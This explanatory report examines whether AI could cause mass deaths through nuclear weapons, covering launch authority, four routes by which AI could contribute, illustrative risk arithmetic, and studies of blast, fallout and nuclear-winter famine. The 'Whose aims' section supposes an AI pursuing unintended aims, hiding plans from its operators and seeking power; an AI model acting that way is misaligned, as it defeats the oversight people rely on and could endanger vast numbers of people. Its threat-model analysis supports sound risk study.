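# Could AI cause mass deaths with nuclear weapons? Fissile material, delivery and launch security

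## What would have to happen for AI to cause mass deaths with nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapon is a bomb or warhead that gets its explosive energy from reactions in the nuclei of atoms. The United States built the first ones and dropped two on Japan in 1945. Nine states have them today. Since 1945, people have mostly worried about a deliberate war between nuclear-armed states, a war started by error, and the spread of weapons to new owners. Artificial intelligence (AI) could affect all three. The term covers narrow military software, such as programs that sort satellite or radar data, and general systems that can write, reason, program and operate computers. Frontier models are the most capable general systems at a given time.

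Could a capable AI, acting alone or used by people, cause a nuclear attack that kills hundreds of millions of people or most of humanity? The answer depends on what would have to happen, in what order, and how likely each step is.

### Three different outcomes

Discussions of nuclear catastrophe often conflate three outcomes. "Mass casualties" here means at least ten million deaths. The death of most of the population means that more than half of humanity dies, which is over four billion people, or about 400 times the threshold for mass casualties. Extinction means that everyone dies, which is much harder to cause than the death of most people. Even if 99.99% of people died, more than 800,000 would still be alive.

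The distinction matters because an argument about one outcome may not apply to another. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reports his team's judgement that nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone even if an AI launched all of them. He still calls such an attack cataclysmic. His team set out to study only extinction, and its judgement does not rule out ten million deaths, or a billion.

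### Material, weapon, delivery, order

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which can sustain the chain reaction of a nuclear explosion. In practice, this is either highly enriched uranium, in which the isotope U-235 makes up at least 20% of the uranium, or separated plutonium, which has been chemically removed from used reactor fuel. The weapon is the whole device built around that material. Its yield is the energy of its explosion, measured in kilotons or megatons (thousands or millions of tons) of TNT.

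An actor that has fissile material still has to build a weapon from it. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that North Korea may have produced enough fissile material for at least 90 warheads but has probably assembled only about 60.

A weapon also needs a delivery system, usually a missile or an aircraft, to carry it to a target. Many warheads are in central storage, and their owners would have to install components or load the warheads onto launchers before anyone could fire them.

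Someone must then order the launch. Launch authority is the right to order the use of nuclear weapons. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which a launch is decided and ordered. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) gives an estimate of about 250 separate American NC3 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. NC3 must get a genuine order through even during an attack while never letting a false one through, and these two goals conflict. Permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from being armed without a code, serve the second goal.

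In the United States, only the President can order a nuclear launch. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces the written rule to a 1948 National Security Council decision, which the Department of Defense reaffirmed in 2024. The Congressional Research Service describes how the President would order a launch during an attack. Sensors report incoming missiles, and the President joins an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense and senior commanders, who assess the attack and explain the options. The President picks one, proves his identity with codes from a card he carries, and sends the order to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, which carries it out. Officers may question whether an order is legal, which may lead to changes, but neither they nor Congress can overrule it.

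Missiles from Russia would arrive in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in perhaps half that, so some analysts estimate that the President would have less than ten minutes to decide if he wanted to launch before the warheads landed. Launching at that point, based on sensor reports, is called launch on warning. He could also wait, since submarines at sea would probably survive the attack and be able to retaliate. This ability is called second-strike capability.

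### How many weapons, and who can order their use

Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads at the start of 2026. About 9,745 of them were in military stockpiles for potential use, and most of the rest were retired American and Russian warheads awaiting dismantlement. Some 4,012 were deployed, meaning on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and 2,100 to 2,200 of these were on high alert on ballistic missiles. Russia and the United States together held about 83% of the stockpiled warheads and almost 86% of the total. The global total peaked at roughly 70,300 in 1986, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). The recent decline comes only from dismantling retired warheads, and the number available for use is rising.

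The table lists Kristensen and Korda's estimates next to what Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, could establish about launch authority. Secrecy makes both columns uncertain, especially the one on launch authority.

| State | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total, with retired | Who may order a launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 | Any two of the President, Defence Minister and Chief of the General Staff; possibly the President must be one |
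| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 | President alone |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 | Heads of two committees; in 2019 one man headed both |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 | President, with the agreement of a senior officer on his staff |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 | Prime Minister |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 | Prime Minister |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 | Prime Minister |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 | Prime Minister and Defence Minister (or another minister, if one person holds both posts) |
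| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 | Unknown |

In most of these states, one or two people decide whether to launch, so someone who wanted to bring about a launch would not have to persuade a parliament.

### Four routes

AI could matter in four ways.

1. Building: AI helps a state or a group make nuclear weapons that it could not otherwise have made.
2. Breaking in: an AI, or people using one, get into a launch system and cause a launch that nobody with authority ordered.
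3. Misleading: AI leads the people who hold launch authority to order an attack.
4. Delegation: a state hands AI part of the decision.

Each of these requires several steps, all of which must succeed. To cause mass deaths by building weapons, someone must want them, try to get them, obtain fissile material, make a working device, produce enough of them, deliver them and use them. AI must also make the difference in at least one step, or the deaths would have happened without it. Producing enough weapons is hard even for a state. North Korea tested its first device in 2006 and has about 60 warheads two decades later.

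The other three routes skip most of this because they start from existing weapons, many of them already on missiles. That is the main reason not to judge the whole danger by how hard it is to make a bomb.

To hijack a launch, an intruder would have to reach a critical part of the launch system, produce an order that crews or machines accept as genuine, get past the locks, and do all this before anyone intervenes. Writers on AI have warned of threats to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) for some years. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) describes states using cyber capabilities to disable an opponent's nuclear command, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that AI in an adversary's hands could pose new threats to command and control. Neither of these is the same as a hijacked launch. A disabled command system sends no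 orders, though it could still start a war if a government mistook the failure for the start of an attack. That danger depends on what leaders believe, so it belongs to the chain in which they are misled.

That chain requires false or slanted information to reach the right people. They have to believe it, no other source can correct it in time, they have to choose a nuclear response over the alternatives, and their subordinates have to obey. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) describes a scenario in which a computer tells Russia's leaders that American missiles are on the way and shows them a high-resolution map. They might trust it, and they could not ask it for its reasons as they could a human analyst. The World Economic Forum (2018) reported on a RAND paper with a similar premise, that computers might lead humans into devastating decisions. Korda, in SIPRI's *Increasing focus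 on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), said that one can no longer assume leaders in increasingly authoritarian systems will get accurate data in a nuclear crisis, with or without AI. However, the United States received false warnings of attack several times during the Cold War and did not launch, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some analysts think a President would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out strike. The chain broke in those Cold War cases because people did not believe the warnings, but humans did most of the interpreting then.

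For delegation to cause mass deaths, a state would have to let an AI system's output decide, or nearly decide, whether to use nuclear weapons. The system would then have to be wrong, with no person catching the error in time. Kristensen and Korda say that AI already contributes to many nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, but that analysts assume it mainly supports maintenance, training and routine monitoring, well away from launch authority. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) collects statements in favour of human control by seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, but lists none by Israel or North Korea. Under American definitions, a human "in the loop" must decide before the weapon acts, while a human "on the loop" can only step in to stop it. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear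 nexus* (2025) finds little clarity about what governments mean by such terms, so a state's practice could differ considerably from what its statement seems to promise.

AI could also raise the risk of nuclear war without anyone being hacked or deceived. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that AI-based intelligence could reveal where an opponent keeps its warheads, missiles and submarines. A first strike would then carry less risk of retaliation, and every nuclear power would have to fear losing its forces. Leaders who fear losing their ability to retaliate have less time to check a warning and more reason to automate the response, which makes several steps in both the misleading and delegation chains more likely.

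### How the links multiply and the routes add up

For a chain, the probability of the final outcome is the product of the probabilities of its links, each one taken on the assumption that the earlier links have held:

P(route) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × …

All the numbers in the following example are invented and estimate nothing. Take the break-in route over some fixed period:

- someone with a capable AI makes a serious attempt: 0.5
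- the attempt reaches a system that carries launch orders: 0.1
- it produces an order that the receiving end accepts as genuine: 0.02
- nobody stops the launch: 0.3
- the launch, with any retaliation, kills at least ten million people: 0.5

The product is 0.00015, or 15 chances in 100,000. Two of the links have a probability of 0.5, but the product is still small, largely because another link is only 0.02. Raising that link to 0.2 would raise the result tenfold, and if it were zero, the route would be impossible whatever the other numbers were. The last link also depends on the outcome in question, and its probability would be lower for "kills most people" or "kills everyone".

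The probabilities of the separate routes are added, not multiplied, because only one route has to succeed. Suppose the probability is 0.0001 for building, 0.01 for misleading and 0.002 for delegation. Adding these to the 0.00015 for intrusion gives 0.01225, or about 1.2%. (This counts cases where two routes both succeed twice; if the routes are independent, the exact figure is 0.01223.) The misleading route accounts for more than four-fifths of the total, while perfect protection against intruders would lower it only to 0.0121. Someone could therefore be right that hacking a launch system is close to impossible and still know very little about the overall risk.

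Multiplying the probabilities of each step in a chain can understate or overstate the risk. It understates the risk when an analyst treats steps that depend on the same capability as independent, because those steps tend to succeed or fail together. For example, an analyst might give the forged order a probability of 0.02 because that is the figure for an average attacker, but the right figure for an attacker who has already got into the system might be 0.2. Splitting the chain into too many steps also understates the risk. Twenty steps at a cautious 0.9 each multiply to 0.12, even if most of them were really near-certain. Leaving steps out overstates the risk, and analysts most often do this by going straight from what an AI could do to what would happen, without allowing for whether anyone would try it or stop it.

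### Whose aims

"Someone with a capable AI" could be a person, a group or a government. The AI itself could also make the attempt, pursuing aims that its makers did not intend. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* calls the dangers that arise from human decisions "misuse risks" and puts takeover by a power-seeking AI under "accident risks". One of its examples of misuse is an extinction-level war waged with an aligned AI, meaning one that does what its operators want. The AI's reliable obedience would add to the danger in that case.

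Different links matter most in the two cases. A government that wants to use AI against an enemy's arsenal already has a motive, staff, money and perhaps weapons of its own, but fear of retaliation against its cities may stop it at the first link. An AI acting for itself might not share that fear, but it would first need an aim that mass death served. It would also have to hide its plans from the people who run it while getting physical work done, and people still guard the warheads and carry out launches.

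AI could also contribute to a nuclear war that nobody intended. The 2022 survey mentions a conflict-prediction system that gives a faulty warning of imminent attack. This case replaces the link "someone makes a serious attempt" with the chance that a fault occurs during a crisis, when leaders are most ready to believe the warning.

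## How many people nuclear explosions would kill directly

Whatever caused a nuclear attack, its heat, blast, radiation and fallout would kill people in and around the places attacked, within minutes or over some weeks. Hunger could then kill people anywhere, if smoke from burning cities cooled the climate and harvests failed. The direct deaths are easier to estimate than those from hunger, because researchers have records from two real attacks and about 520 test explosions above ground. The two attacks, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, caused more than 200,000 deaths in the short term, according to the review *The impacts of war on health, human rights, and the environment*.

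### Heat, blast, radiation and fallout

A nuclear explosion gives off an intense flash of heat. According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), the flash can burn people and start fires kilometres away, though walls and other opaque objects block it. The slower shock wave collapses buildings on the people inside them and starts more fires by breaking open fuel tanks and pipes.

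Those fires can release far more energy than the bomb. About 20 minutes after the explosion in Hiroshima, many small fires began to merge into a firestorm, a single huge fire that draws in wind from all sides. It reached full strength after two to three hours, died down after about six, and burned some 13 square kilometres. *Rapidly expanding nuclear arsenals in Pakistan and India* (Toon, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) estimates that the firestorm may have released more than 1,000 times the energy of the explosion.

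The explosion also emits neutrons and gamma rays in its first moments. A large dose of this prompt radiation kills within days or weeks. Air absorbs the radiation, so larger weapons extend its range only slightly. The blast or heat from a large weapon would kill almost everyone close enough to receive a deadly dose.

Fallout comes later. If a weapon explodes on or near the ground, the fireball draws up soil, and radioactive material sticks to it. The heavier particles come down within about a day, mostly downwind, while they are still very dangerous. Finer particles stay in the air longer, spread around the world and lose most of their radioactivity before they land. A weapon that explodes high above the ground lifts little soil and so causes little local fallout.

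The dose rate from fallout falls quickly, roughly as t^(−1.2), where t is the time since the explosion. After two days it is about a hundredth of what it was after one hour, and after two weeks about a thousandth. People who can stay in a cellar for those two weeks avoid most of the dose.

### Why destruction grows more slowly than yield

A blast wave weakens as it spreads through a volume of air. The volume in which it stays above a given strength is proportional to the energy released, that is, to the yield Y. Since volume grows with the cube of the radius r, and area with its square:

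r ∝ Y^(1/3), so A ∝ r² ∝ Y^(2/3)

Increasing the yield eightfold therefore doubles the radius of destruction and quadruples the area. A one-megaton weapon has about 67 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb (about 15 kilotons), but its blast destroys only about 16 times the area. Terrain also affects the damage. The Nagasaki bomb was more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb but destroyed less, probably because it exploded over a valley.

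Toon and colleagues' 2019 figures roughly fit the rule. They imply that the area in which blast can destroy reinforced concrete buildings is about 3.8 times as large at 100 kilotons as at 15 kilotons, compared with 3.5 times under the rule.

The area that receives enough heat to start fires grows in direct proportion to yield, because heat spreads over the surface of a sphere and the amount reaching each square metre is proportional to Y/r². This holds for fairly small yields, but over longer distances the air absorbs and scatters more of the heat. On this basis, Toon, Robock and Turco (2008), in *Environmental consequences of nuclear war*, scaled up Hiroshima's 13 square kilometres of fire to 86.6 for a 100-kiloton weapon, compared with about 46 under the two-thirds rule.

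The choice between the two greatly affects estimates of deaths, because Toon and his co-authors also scaled the zone in which people die in proportion to yield. That scaling assumes modern cities would burn as Hiroshima did. The National Academies warn that past urban fires may be poor guides, since building materials, city layouts and fire safety standards have changed. If many fires failed to spread, the estimates for larger weapons would be too high.

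Deaths also rise more slowly than yield because larger explosions reach suburbs and countryside, where fewer people live. For one city it models, *Nuclear war between Israel and Iran* gives about twice as many deaths when the yield is 3.3 times as large.

### Estimates for whole wars

Most estimates of direct deaths in the nuclear famine literature start from Hiroshima. Researchers take the share of people who died at each distance from that explosion, scale the curve to other yields, and apply it to data on where people live today.

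Toon and colleagues applied this method in 2019 to an imagined war between India and Pakistan in 2025. Each country has 250 weapons. India holds back 100 in case China joins in, some weapons on both sides fail, and others hit troops or isolated bases. That leaves 250 explosions in the air over urban areas, 150 in India and 100 in Pakistan. About 50 million people die if each weapon has a yield of 15 kilotons, and about 125 million if the yield is 100 kilotons. The lower figure roughly equals the number of people killed in the Second World War, but the deaths in this scenario could occur within a week.

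The lower figure is also better supported. The two countries' tests had yields of 12 to 45 kilotons, and nobody outside their governments knows whether they have working 100-kiloton weapons. Their arsenals have also grown less than the scenario assumes. Kristensen and Korda's estimates for 2026 total 360 warheads for the two countries, compared with 500 in the scenario.

In 2008, Toon and colleagues considered a war between the United States and Russia in which 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each would explode over urban areas, including in China and several American allies. They estimated that 770 million people would be killed or injured, including in attacks on India and Pakistan. Later famine studies leave out the attacks on those two countries and estimate 360 million direct deaths, about one in twenty people worldwide.

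That number of explosions exceeds the 4,012 warheads now deployed worldwide, though thousands more are in storage. The National Academies consider 2,000 warheads plausible for a large war between major powers, and think a state would more likely use about half its arsenal than all of it. Using half as many weapons would reduce deaths by less than half, because the later explosions in the 2008 model fall on less crowded places.

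A team at Princeton University developed a simulation called Plan A, in which a conventional war in Europe escalates by stages. According to Arms Control Today's *Plan A* (2020), the team used independent assessments of both sides' forces, war plans and likely targets, and calculated casualties with data from NUKEMAP, a public online tool.

*Plan A* (Glaser, 2022) simulates a nuclear war between Russia and NATO that kills 34.1 million people and injures 57.4 million. Russia fires a nuclear warning shot, and NATO answers with a single strike. Russia then uses 300 warheads against NATO bases and troops, and NATO replies with about 180. NATO next fires 600 at Russia's nuclear forces, and Russia launches its missiles on warning, before they are destroyed. Finally, each side attacks the other's largest cities and economic centres. Glaser told Princeton Alumni Weekly that the team did not mean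 the simulation as a forecast or as the most likely course of events.

| War | Weapons | Yield of each | Total yield | Direct deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan, 50 weapons each | 100 | 15 kt | 1.5 Mt | 27 million |
| India–Pakistan, 2025 scenario | 250 | 15 kt | 3.75 Mt | about 50 million |
| Same, larger weapons | 250 | 50 kt | 12.5 Mt | almost 100 million |
| Same, larger still | 250 | 100 kt | 25 Mt | about 125 million |
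| India–Pakistan, largest version | 500 | 100 kt | 50 Mt | 164 million |
| United States–Russia, with allies and China | 4,400 | 100 kt | 440 Mt | 360 million |
| Plan A | at least 1,380 | mixed | no total given | 34 million |

The weapons in the first six rows are those that explode over urban areas. The Plan A figure is the sum of the stages for which Glaser gives numbers, so it leaves out Russia's response to the strike on its nuclear forces.

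Every war in the table passes the threshold for mass casualties. In the smallest, 100 weapons kill an average of 270,000 people each. At that average, killing ten million people would take a few dozen Hiroshima-type weapons.

Plan A involves more than five times as many weapons as the hypothetical 2025 war between India and Pakistan, yet its death toll is lower than any of the three estimates for that war, mainly because of what the weapons hit. The final attack on cities accounts for 85.3 million of Plan A's 91.5 million dead and injured. The earlier stages use well over 1,000 warheads but account for only about six million.

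A war against military targets could kill more than ten million people. Plan A leaves out fallout, and attacks on missile silos would cause a great deal of it, because silos are hardened and attackers would use ground bursts to destroy them. Glaser cites a 2001 study by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, which found that an attack on a single Russian missile field would cause several million deaths in the surrounding region.

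Many military targets also lie in or near cities. Toon and colleagues describe a late-1980s study in which Brian Bush, Richard Small and colleagues modelled a Soviet attack on 3,030 American bases, refineries, harbours and similar sites. The modelled attack destroyed half of the country's urban area, although it did not target cities as such.

American planners once expected much higher tolls than Plan A's. The National Security Archive's *335 Million Dead* (2019) describes the US war plan of 1962, under which an all-out attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies would have killed 335 million people within 72 hours. That was about a tenth of the world's population then, and it excludes any Americans killed in retaliation. About half the Soviet population would have died.

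### Whether explosions and fallout could kill most people

None of these wars comes close to killing more than half of humanity directly. One way to check this is to assume an attack much worse than the arsenals allow and estimate how many people it would kill.

Suppose that 14,000 warheads, about the world total in 2019, each had a yield of one megaton. Suppose also that all of them exploded on the ground and that no two fallout zones overlapped. A one-megaton ground burst can expose about 8,000 square kilometres to more than 100 rads an hour. A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and a dose of about 400 kills roughly half of the people who receive it, so a few hours outdoors could be fatal. The total area is:

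14,000 × 8,000 km² = 112 million km²

The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, so dangerous fallout would cover three-quarters of it. That area could include the homes of most people, which means this calculation alone cannot rule out the death of most of humanity. The case against that outcome depends on how unrealistic the assumptions are.

The number of warheads and their yields matter most. The world now has about 12,200 warheads, not 14,000. Many submarine warheads in the American, British and French arsenals have yields of about 100 kilotons. If the area of dangerous fallout is roughly proportional to yield, fallout from a ground burst of that size would cover about 800 square kilometres. At that yield, fallout from all 4,012 deployed warheads would cover 3.2 million square kilometres, or about 2% of the world's land. Toon and colleagues note that the average American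 or Russian yield is higher than 100 kilotons, but even an average of 300 kilotons would raise the share to only about 6%.

Even these figures hold only if every weapon explodes on the ground and none of the fallout overlaps. In a real war, many weapons would explode in the air, particularly over cities, and cause little local fallout. Others would strike close together. In the study by Bush and his colleagues, the blast zones around the 3,030 targets overlapped so much that they formed only 348 separate sites. Wind would also spread fallout unevenly, leaving gaps, and much of it would fall on the sea or on thinly populated land around missile fields.

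*Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe* (Ranjithkumar et al., 2026) models a smaller case, with a hundred 15-kiloton ground bursts spread evenly over the Ukraine–Russia border region, where about 30 million people live. Over 48 hours, fallout would expose about 980,000 people to at least one sievert (about 100 rads). About 170,000 of them would receive at least five sieverts, a dose that would probably kill most of them without treatment. These doses assume people stay outdoors, so shelter would lower them. But the calculation also assumes the population is spread evenly across the region, and a plume that crossed a city would expose many more people.

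Blast covers far less ground than fallout. A one-megaton explosion can knock down most houses over about 155 square kilometres, so even the hypothetical 14,000 explosions would do this over only about 2.2 million square kilometres, or 1.5% of the world's land.

But the share of land burned is a poor guide to the share of people killed, because people are concentrated in cities. In the 2008 model, 1,000 weapons burn about 87,000 square kilometres of the United States, or roughly 1% of its land. 48% of Americans would be within about five kilometres of an explosion, and 20% could die outright. The war with 4,400 weapons would burn about 0.25% of the world's land and kill about 5% of its people. In both cases, an estimate of deaths based on land area alone would be about twenty times too low.

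Even so, the nuclear-armed states have too few people for a war among them to kill most of humanity directly. The nine states have about 3.8 billion inhabitants, a little under half of the world's population. To kill most people directly, an attack would also have to devastate many other countries, including large parts of Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia that an attacker would have little reason to target. Direct human extinction is even less plausible, and the review *Extinction of the human species* judges it unlikely.

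Deaths from fallout remain the largest gap in the estimates. Toon and colleagues left them out in 2019, though they warned that fallout from ground bursts could kill more people than the explosions they counted. The National Academies' study excluded them too. Robock, Xia and Mian (2026), in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, report that the US Defense Department's own models cover blast and some fallout effects but not the wider consequences. The three researchers expect a United Nations panel to publish a study in 2027 that includes radiation. If fallout doubled the deaths in the largest war in the table, the total would be 720 million, or about 9% of the people alive today. Estimates in which a nuclear war kills most of humanity reach that total by adding deaths from famine.

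## Famine after nuclear war: smoke, cooling and crop loss

Nuclear winter is the global cooling that would follow if nuclear explosions set cities on fire and the fires sent enough soot into the upper atmosphere. Researchers described it in the early 1980s, and it is the main reason a nuclear war could kill people in countries that nobody attacked. The soot would spread around the world and block some sunlight, so the land would cool and harvests would fail. Countries would then stop exporting food, and people would starve.

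The National Academies call knowledge of the climate system relatively robust, but find that scientists understand far less about how a war would be fought, how cities would burn and how societies would react.

### How soot could darken the whole planet

Rain and snow wash most smoke out of the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, within about a week. This layer extends up to about 7 kilometres at the poles and 20 at the Equator. The stratosphere, the next layer up, has almost no rain and little vertical mixing, so particles stay there for years. A fire therefore has little effect on the climate unless its smoke reaches the stratosphere or gets close to it.

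Sunlight can lift smoke higher than the fire's own heat carries it. Soot is black, so it absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises with that air. The National Academies cite observations of smoke from Australian wildfires that rose this way from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March 2020. These observations support the mechanism, but only at a small scale, since the smoke from those fires and from Canada's 2017 fires contained at most about 0.02 teragrams (Tg) of soot (1 Tg is one million tonnes). The smallest war modelled in the main famine study puts 250 times as much into the stratosphere.

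There is little evidence from burning cities. The smoke from the Hamburg firestorm of July 1943 reached an estimated 9 to 12 kilometres, roughly where the stratosphere begins at that latitude. The fire in Nagasaki covered about a quarter of the area of the Hiroshima fire, perhaps partly because there was less to burn.

Once soot is in the stratosphere, its effect on sunlight follows from basic optics. The light that gets through falls exponentially with the optical depth τ, which measures how much the smoke absorbs and scatters:

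I = I₀ × e^(−τ)

The first few teragrams of soot therefore reduce sunlight the most, because later ones darken a sky that is already dim. The National Academies compared published simulations and found that each teragram, up to about five, cuts the sunlight reaching the ground by about 2.7 watts per square metre on average, and that each extra teragram after that has a progressively smaller effect. If a war produced half as much soot as expected, the loss of sunlight would fall by less than half.

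Climate models give different estimates of how long the soot would stay aloft. After an injection of 5 Tg, the amount falls to about 37% of its starting value in two to three years in one model and about eight years in another. Assuming simple exponential decay, about 14% of the soot would remain after five years in the first model, taking two and a half years as the midpoint, and 54% in the second. The best-known famine estimates use the model in which soot lasts longer. They are not necessarily too high, because comparisons with measurements suggest that this model, if anything, moves air out of the stratosphere too quickly.

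Land would cool rapidly. The oceans would cool more slowly but could stay cold for decades after the smoke had gone. Rainfall would decline because less water evaporates from a colder surface.

### How Xia and colleagues reach five billion deaths

The case that nuclear war could kill most people rests largely on a 2022 *Nature Food* study by Lili Xia and colleagues. They start with six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 Tg, and match each to a hypothetical war. The first five are between India and Pakistan, and the sixth is the war between the United States and Russia with 4,400 explosions.

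The simulations add the soot to the atmosphere during one week in May and cover the following 15 years. Over cropland, the greatest cooling is 1.5°C with 5 Tg of soot and 14.8°C with 150 Tg. For comparison, the whole planet averaged about 5°C colder than today during the last Ice Age. The cooling peaks within one to two years and lasts for more than ten years.

A crop model then uses the simulated temperature, rainfall and sunlight to calculate harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat. Xia and colleagues assume that other crops decline by the same proportion. A separate model covers sea fishing, which declines less than farming but provides too few calories to replace the lost harvests. With 5 Tg of smoke, the four crops yield 7% fewer calories over the first five years, the largest drop since records began in 1961. With 47 Tg the loss reaches 50%, and with 150 Tg it reaches about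 90% three to four years after the war.

The last step is to estimate how many people would die, given the food available. Xia and colleagues assume that people eat all stored food in the first year and that international trade in food stops, so each country has only what it produces. They also assume that within each country, as many people as possible receive 1,911 kilocalories a day, enough to live and work while underweight, and everyone else receives nothing. They count those without food at the end of the second year as people who would starve.

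It also tests three options for livestock. Farmers could keep their animals as before, stop raising them after the first year, or split the grain now used as feed, giving half to people and the rest to animals. The table uses the third option, which leads to the fewest deaths if trade stops.

| Soot | Weapons on cities | Change in world food calories, year 2 | People without food | Share of population |
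|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kt | +13.5% | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kt | −5.7% | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kt | −17.4% | 1.43 billion | 21% |
| 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kt | −28.1% | 2.08 billion | 31% |
| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kt | −36.7% | 2.51 billion | 37% |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kt | −77.1% | 5.34 billion | 80% |

The shares are of the 6.7 billion people who lived in the studied countries in 2010. Only the share in the last row exceeds half. The explosions in that war would kill about one person in twenty, so nearly all of the deaths needed to reach "most of the population" would come from hunger. The well-known figure of over two billion deaths from an India-Pakistan war depends on the larger scenarios, with at least 250 weapons of 100 kilotons. With 15-kiloton weapons, which are closer to what the two countries have tested, the figure is under one billion.

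In the first row, 255 million people starve because trade halts, even though eating animal feed gives the world more food than before the war. According to the same study, stopping all trade would leave about 5% of people without food even if harvests were normal.

In the wars between India and Pakistan, the death toll therefore depends heavily on whether countries share food. Even with 47 Tg of soot, there would be enough for everyone if people ate all the grain now fed to animals, wasted no food at home and divided it equally across the world. So the same war and harvests could lead to 2.5 billion deaths from hunger or almost none. Equal sharing is unlikely, since more than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020 even though the world produced more than enough food. But governments could save hundreds of millions of people without sharing food equally.

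Sharing food would help much less with 150 Tg of smoke. Even if people ate half of the feed grain and wasted no food at home, world food calories would be 71% lower than in 2010. That leaves roughly 820 kilocalories per person per day, enough to keep about 43% of people alive at 1,911 kilocalories each. Even with perfect sharing, the rest would starve unless people found other sources of food.

The estimates could be too low because they leave out several effects of a large war. Farms would probably lack fuel and fertiliser. Soot and nitrogen oxides would damage the ozone layer, exposing crops to more ultraviolet light. The crop model does not include this extra ultraviolet light or killing frosts. Other omissions could make the estimates too high. Farmers could plant hardier varieties or move crops to warmer areas, and the people killed in the war itself would no longer need food. For every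 case above 5 Tg, Xia and colleagues ran one climate model once and then one crop model.

### How much would burn, and how high the smoke would rise

None of these simulations includes a fire. Xia and colleagues place the soot high in the atmosphere at the start and take the amount from earlier estimates. One way to write such an estimate is:

soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per unit area × share that burns × soot per tonne burned × share of soot that reaches the stratosphere

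An error in any factor changes the soot estimate in proportion. Suppose 100 weapons each burn 13 square kilometres, as in Hiroshima. A team led by Benjamin Wagman used a fuel load of 16 grams per square centimetre and assumed that all of it burned, but acknowledged that both figures were uncertain. With those figures, 208 million tonnes of material would burn, and about 2.4% of that mass would have to reach the stratosphere as soot to put 5 Tg there. If the fuel load were only 1 gram per square centimetre and everything else stayed the same, about 0.3 Tg of soot would reach the stratosphere.

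This factor is at the centre of a dispute with Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. In 2018 they simulated how fire would spread through a built-up area after a nuclear explosion and how its smoke would rise, using a low fuel load. As the review *Extinction of the human species* notes, they predicted less soot, less spread and milder consequences than the researchers who warn of famine.

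Alan Robock, Brian Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in 2019 that the simulated area held too little fuel to represent crowded cities in India and Pakistan. A fire with too little fuel stays weak, and its smoke stays low. Reisner's team then published further simulations, including one with about 73 grams of fuel per square centimetre that produced a firestorm with winds of nearly 180 metres a second. The dispute is therefore partly about how much fuel modern cities contain, which surveys of buildings could help settle.

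Moisture also affects how high the smoke rises, because water vapour condensing in the plume releases heat that can lift it several kilometres higher. Reisner's group later worked on adding this heat to its model, so its early results may have underestimated how high the smoke rises. But condensation also produces rain, which removes soot, and the National Academies list this removal among the major unknowns.

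Wagman and colleagues found that either side could be right, depending on how intense the fires are. In their simulations, weaker fires whose smoke rose only 2 to 4 kilometres had a negligible effect on the climate, and the effect grew with the fires' intensity. The National Academies likewise conclude that different reasonable assumptions about the smoke can lead to vastly different predictions for the same war.

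The disagreement goes back to the first studies. According to CamxRisk's sceptical essay *Nuclear Winter* (2024), the physicist Fred Singer argued in 1984 that rain would remove almost all the soot as it rose. A simulation from that year with 200 Tg of soot and a coarse model produced cooling of 15 to 20°C, while a 2019 simulation with 150 Tg and a much finer model produced about 8°C. The essay treats 150 Tg as an upper bound, but Xia and colleagues say a war between the United States and Russia could produce more soot than that.

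The Los Alamos work weakens the case for global famine after a small war, because a hundred fires with too little fuel might put almost no soot into the stratosphere. It is much weaker evidence against famine after a large war, because Reisner's 2018 study modelled a regional war, and thousands of explosions would burn many kinds of city, some dense enough for firestorms. Cutting the soot in the largest scenario tenfold would still leave 15 Tg, close to the amount from which Xia and colleagues estimate more than 900 million deaths, though it would rule out famine killing most of humanity.

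### How many cities would be hit

The number of burning cities matters as much as how they burn. Congress asked the National Academies to review the subject, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, paid for the study. The committee had access to classified information in the first phase. In its 2025 report, it proposed four war scenarios for other researchers to model.

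| Scenario | Warheads | In or next to cities | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large war between major powers | 2,000 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Medium war, such as the United States and China | 400 | 180 | 220 |
| Regional war, such as India and Pakistan | 150 | 20 | 130 |
| Single explosion to show resolve | 1 | 0 | 1 |

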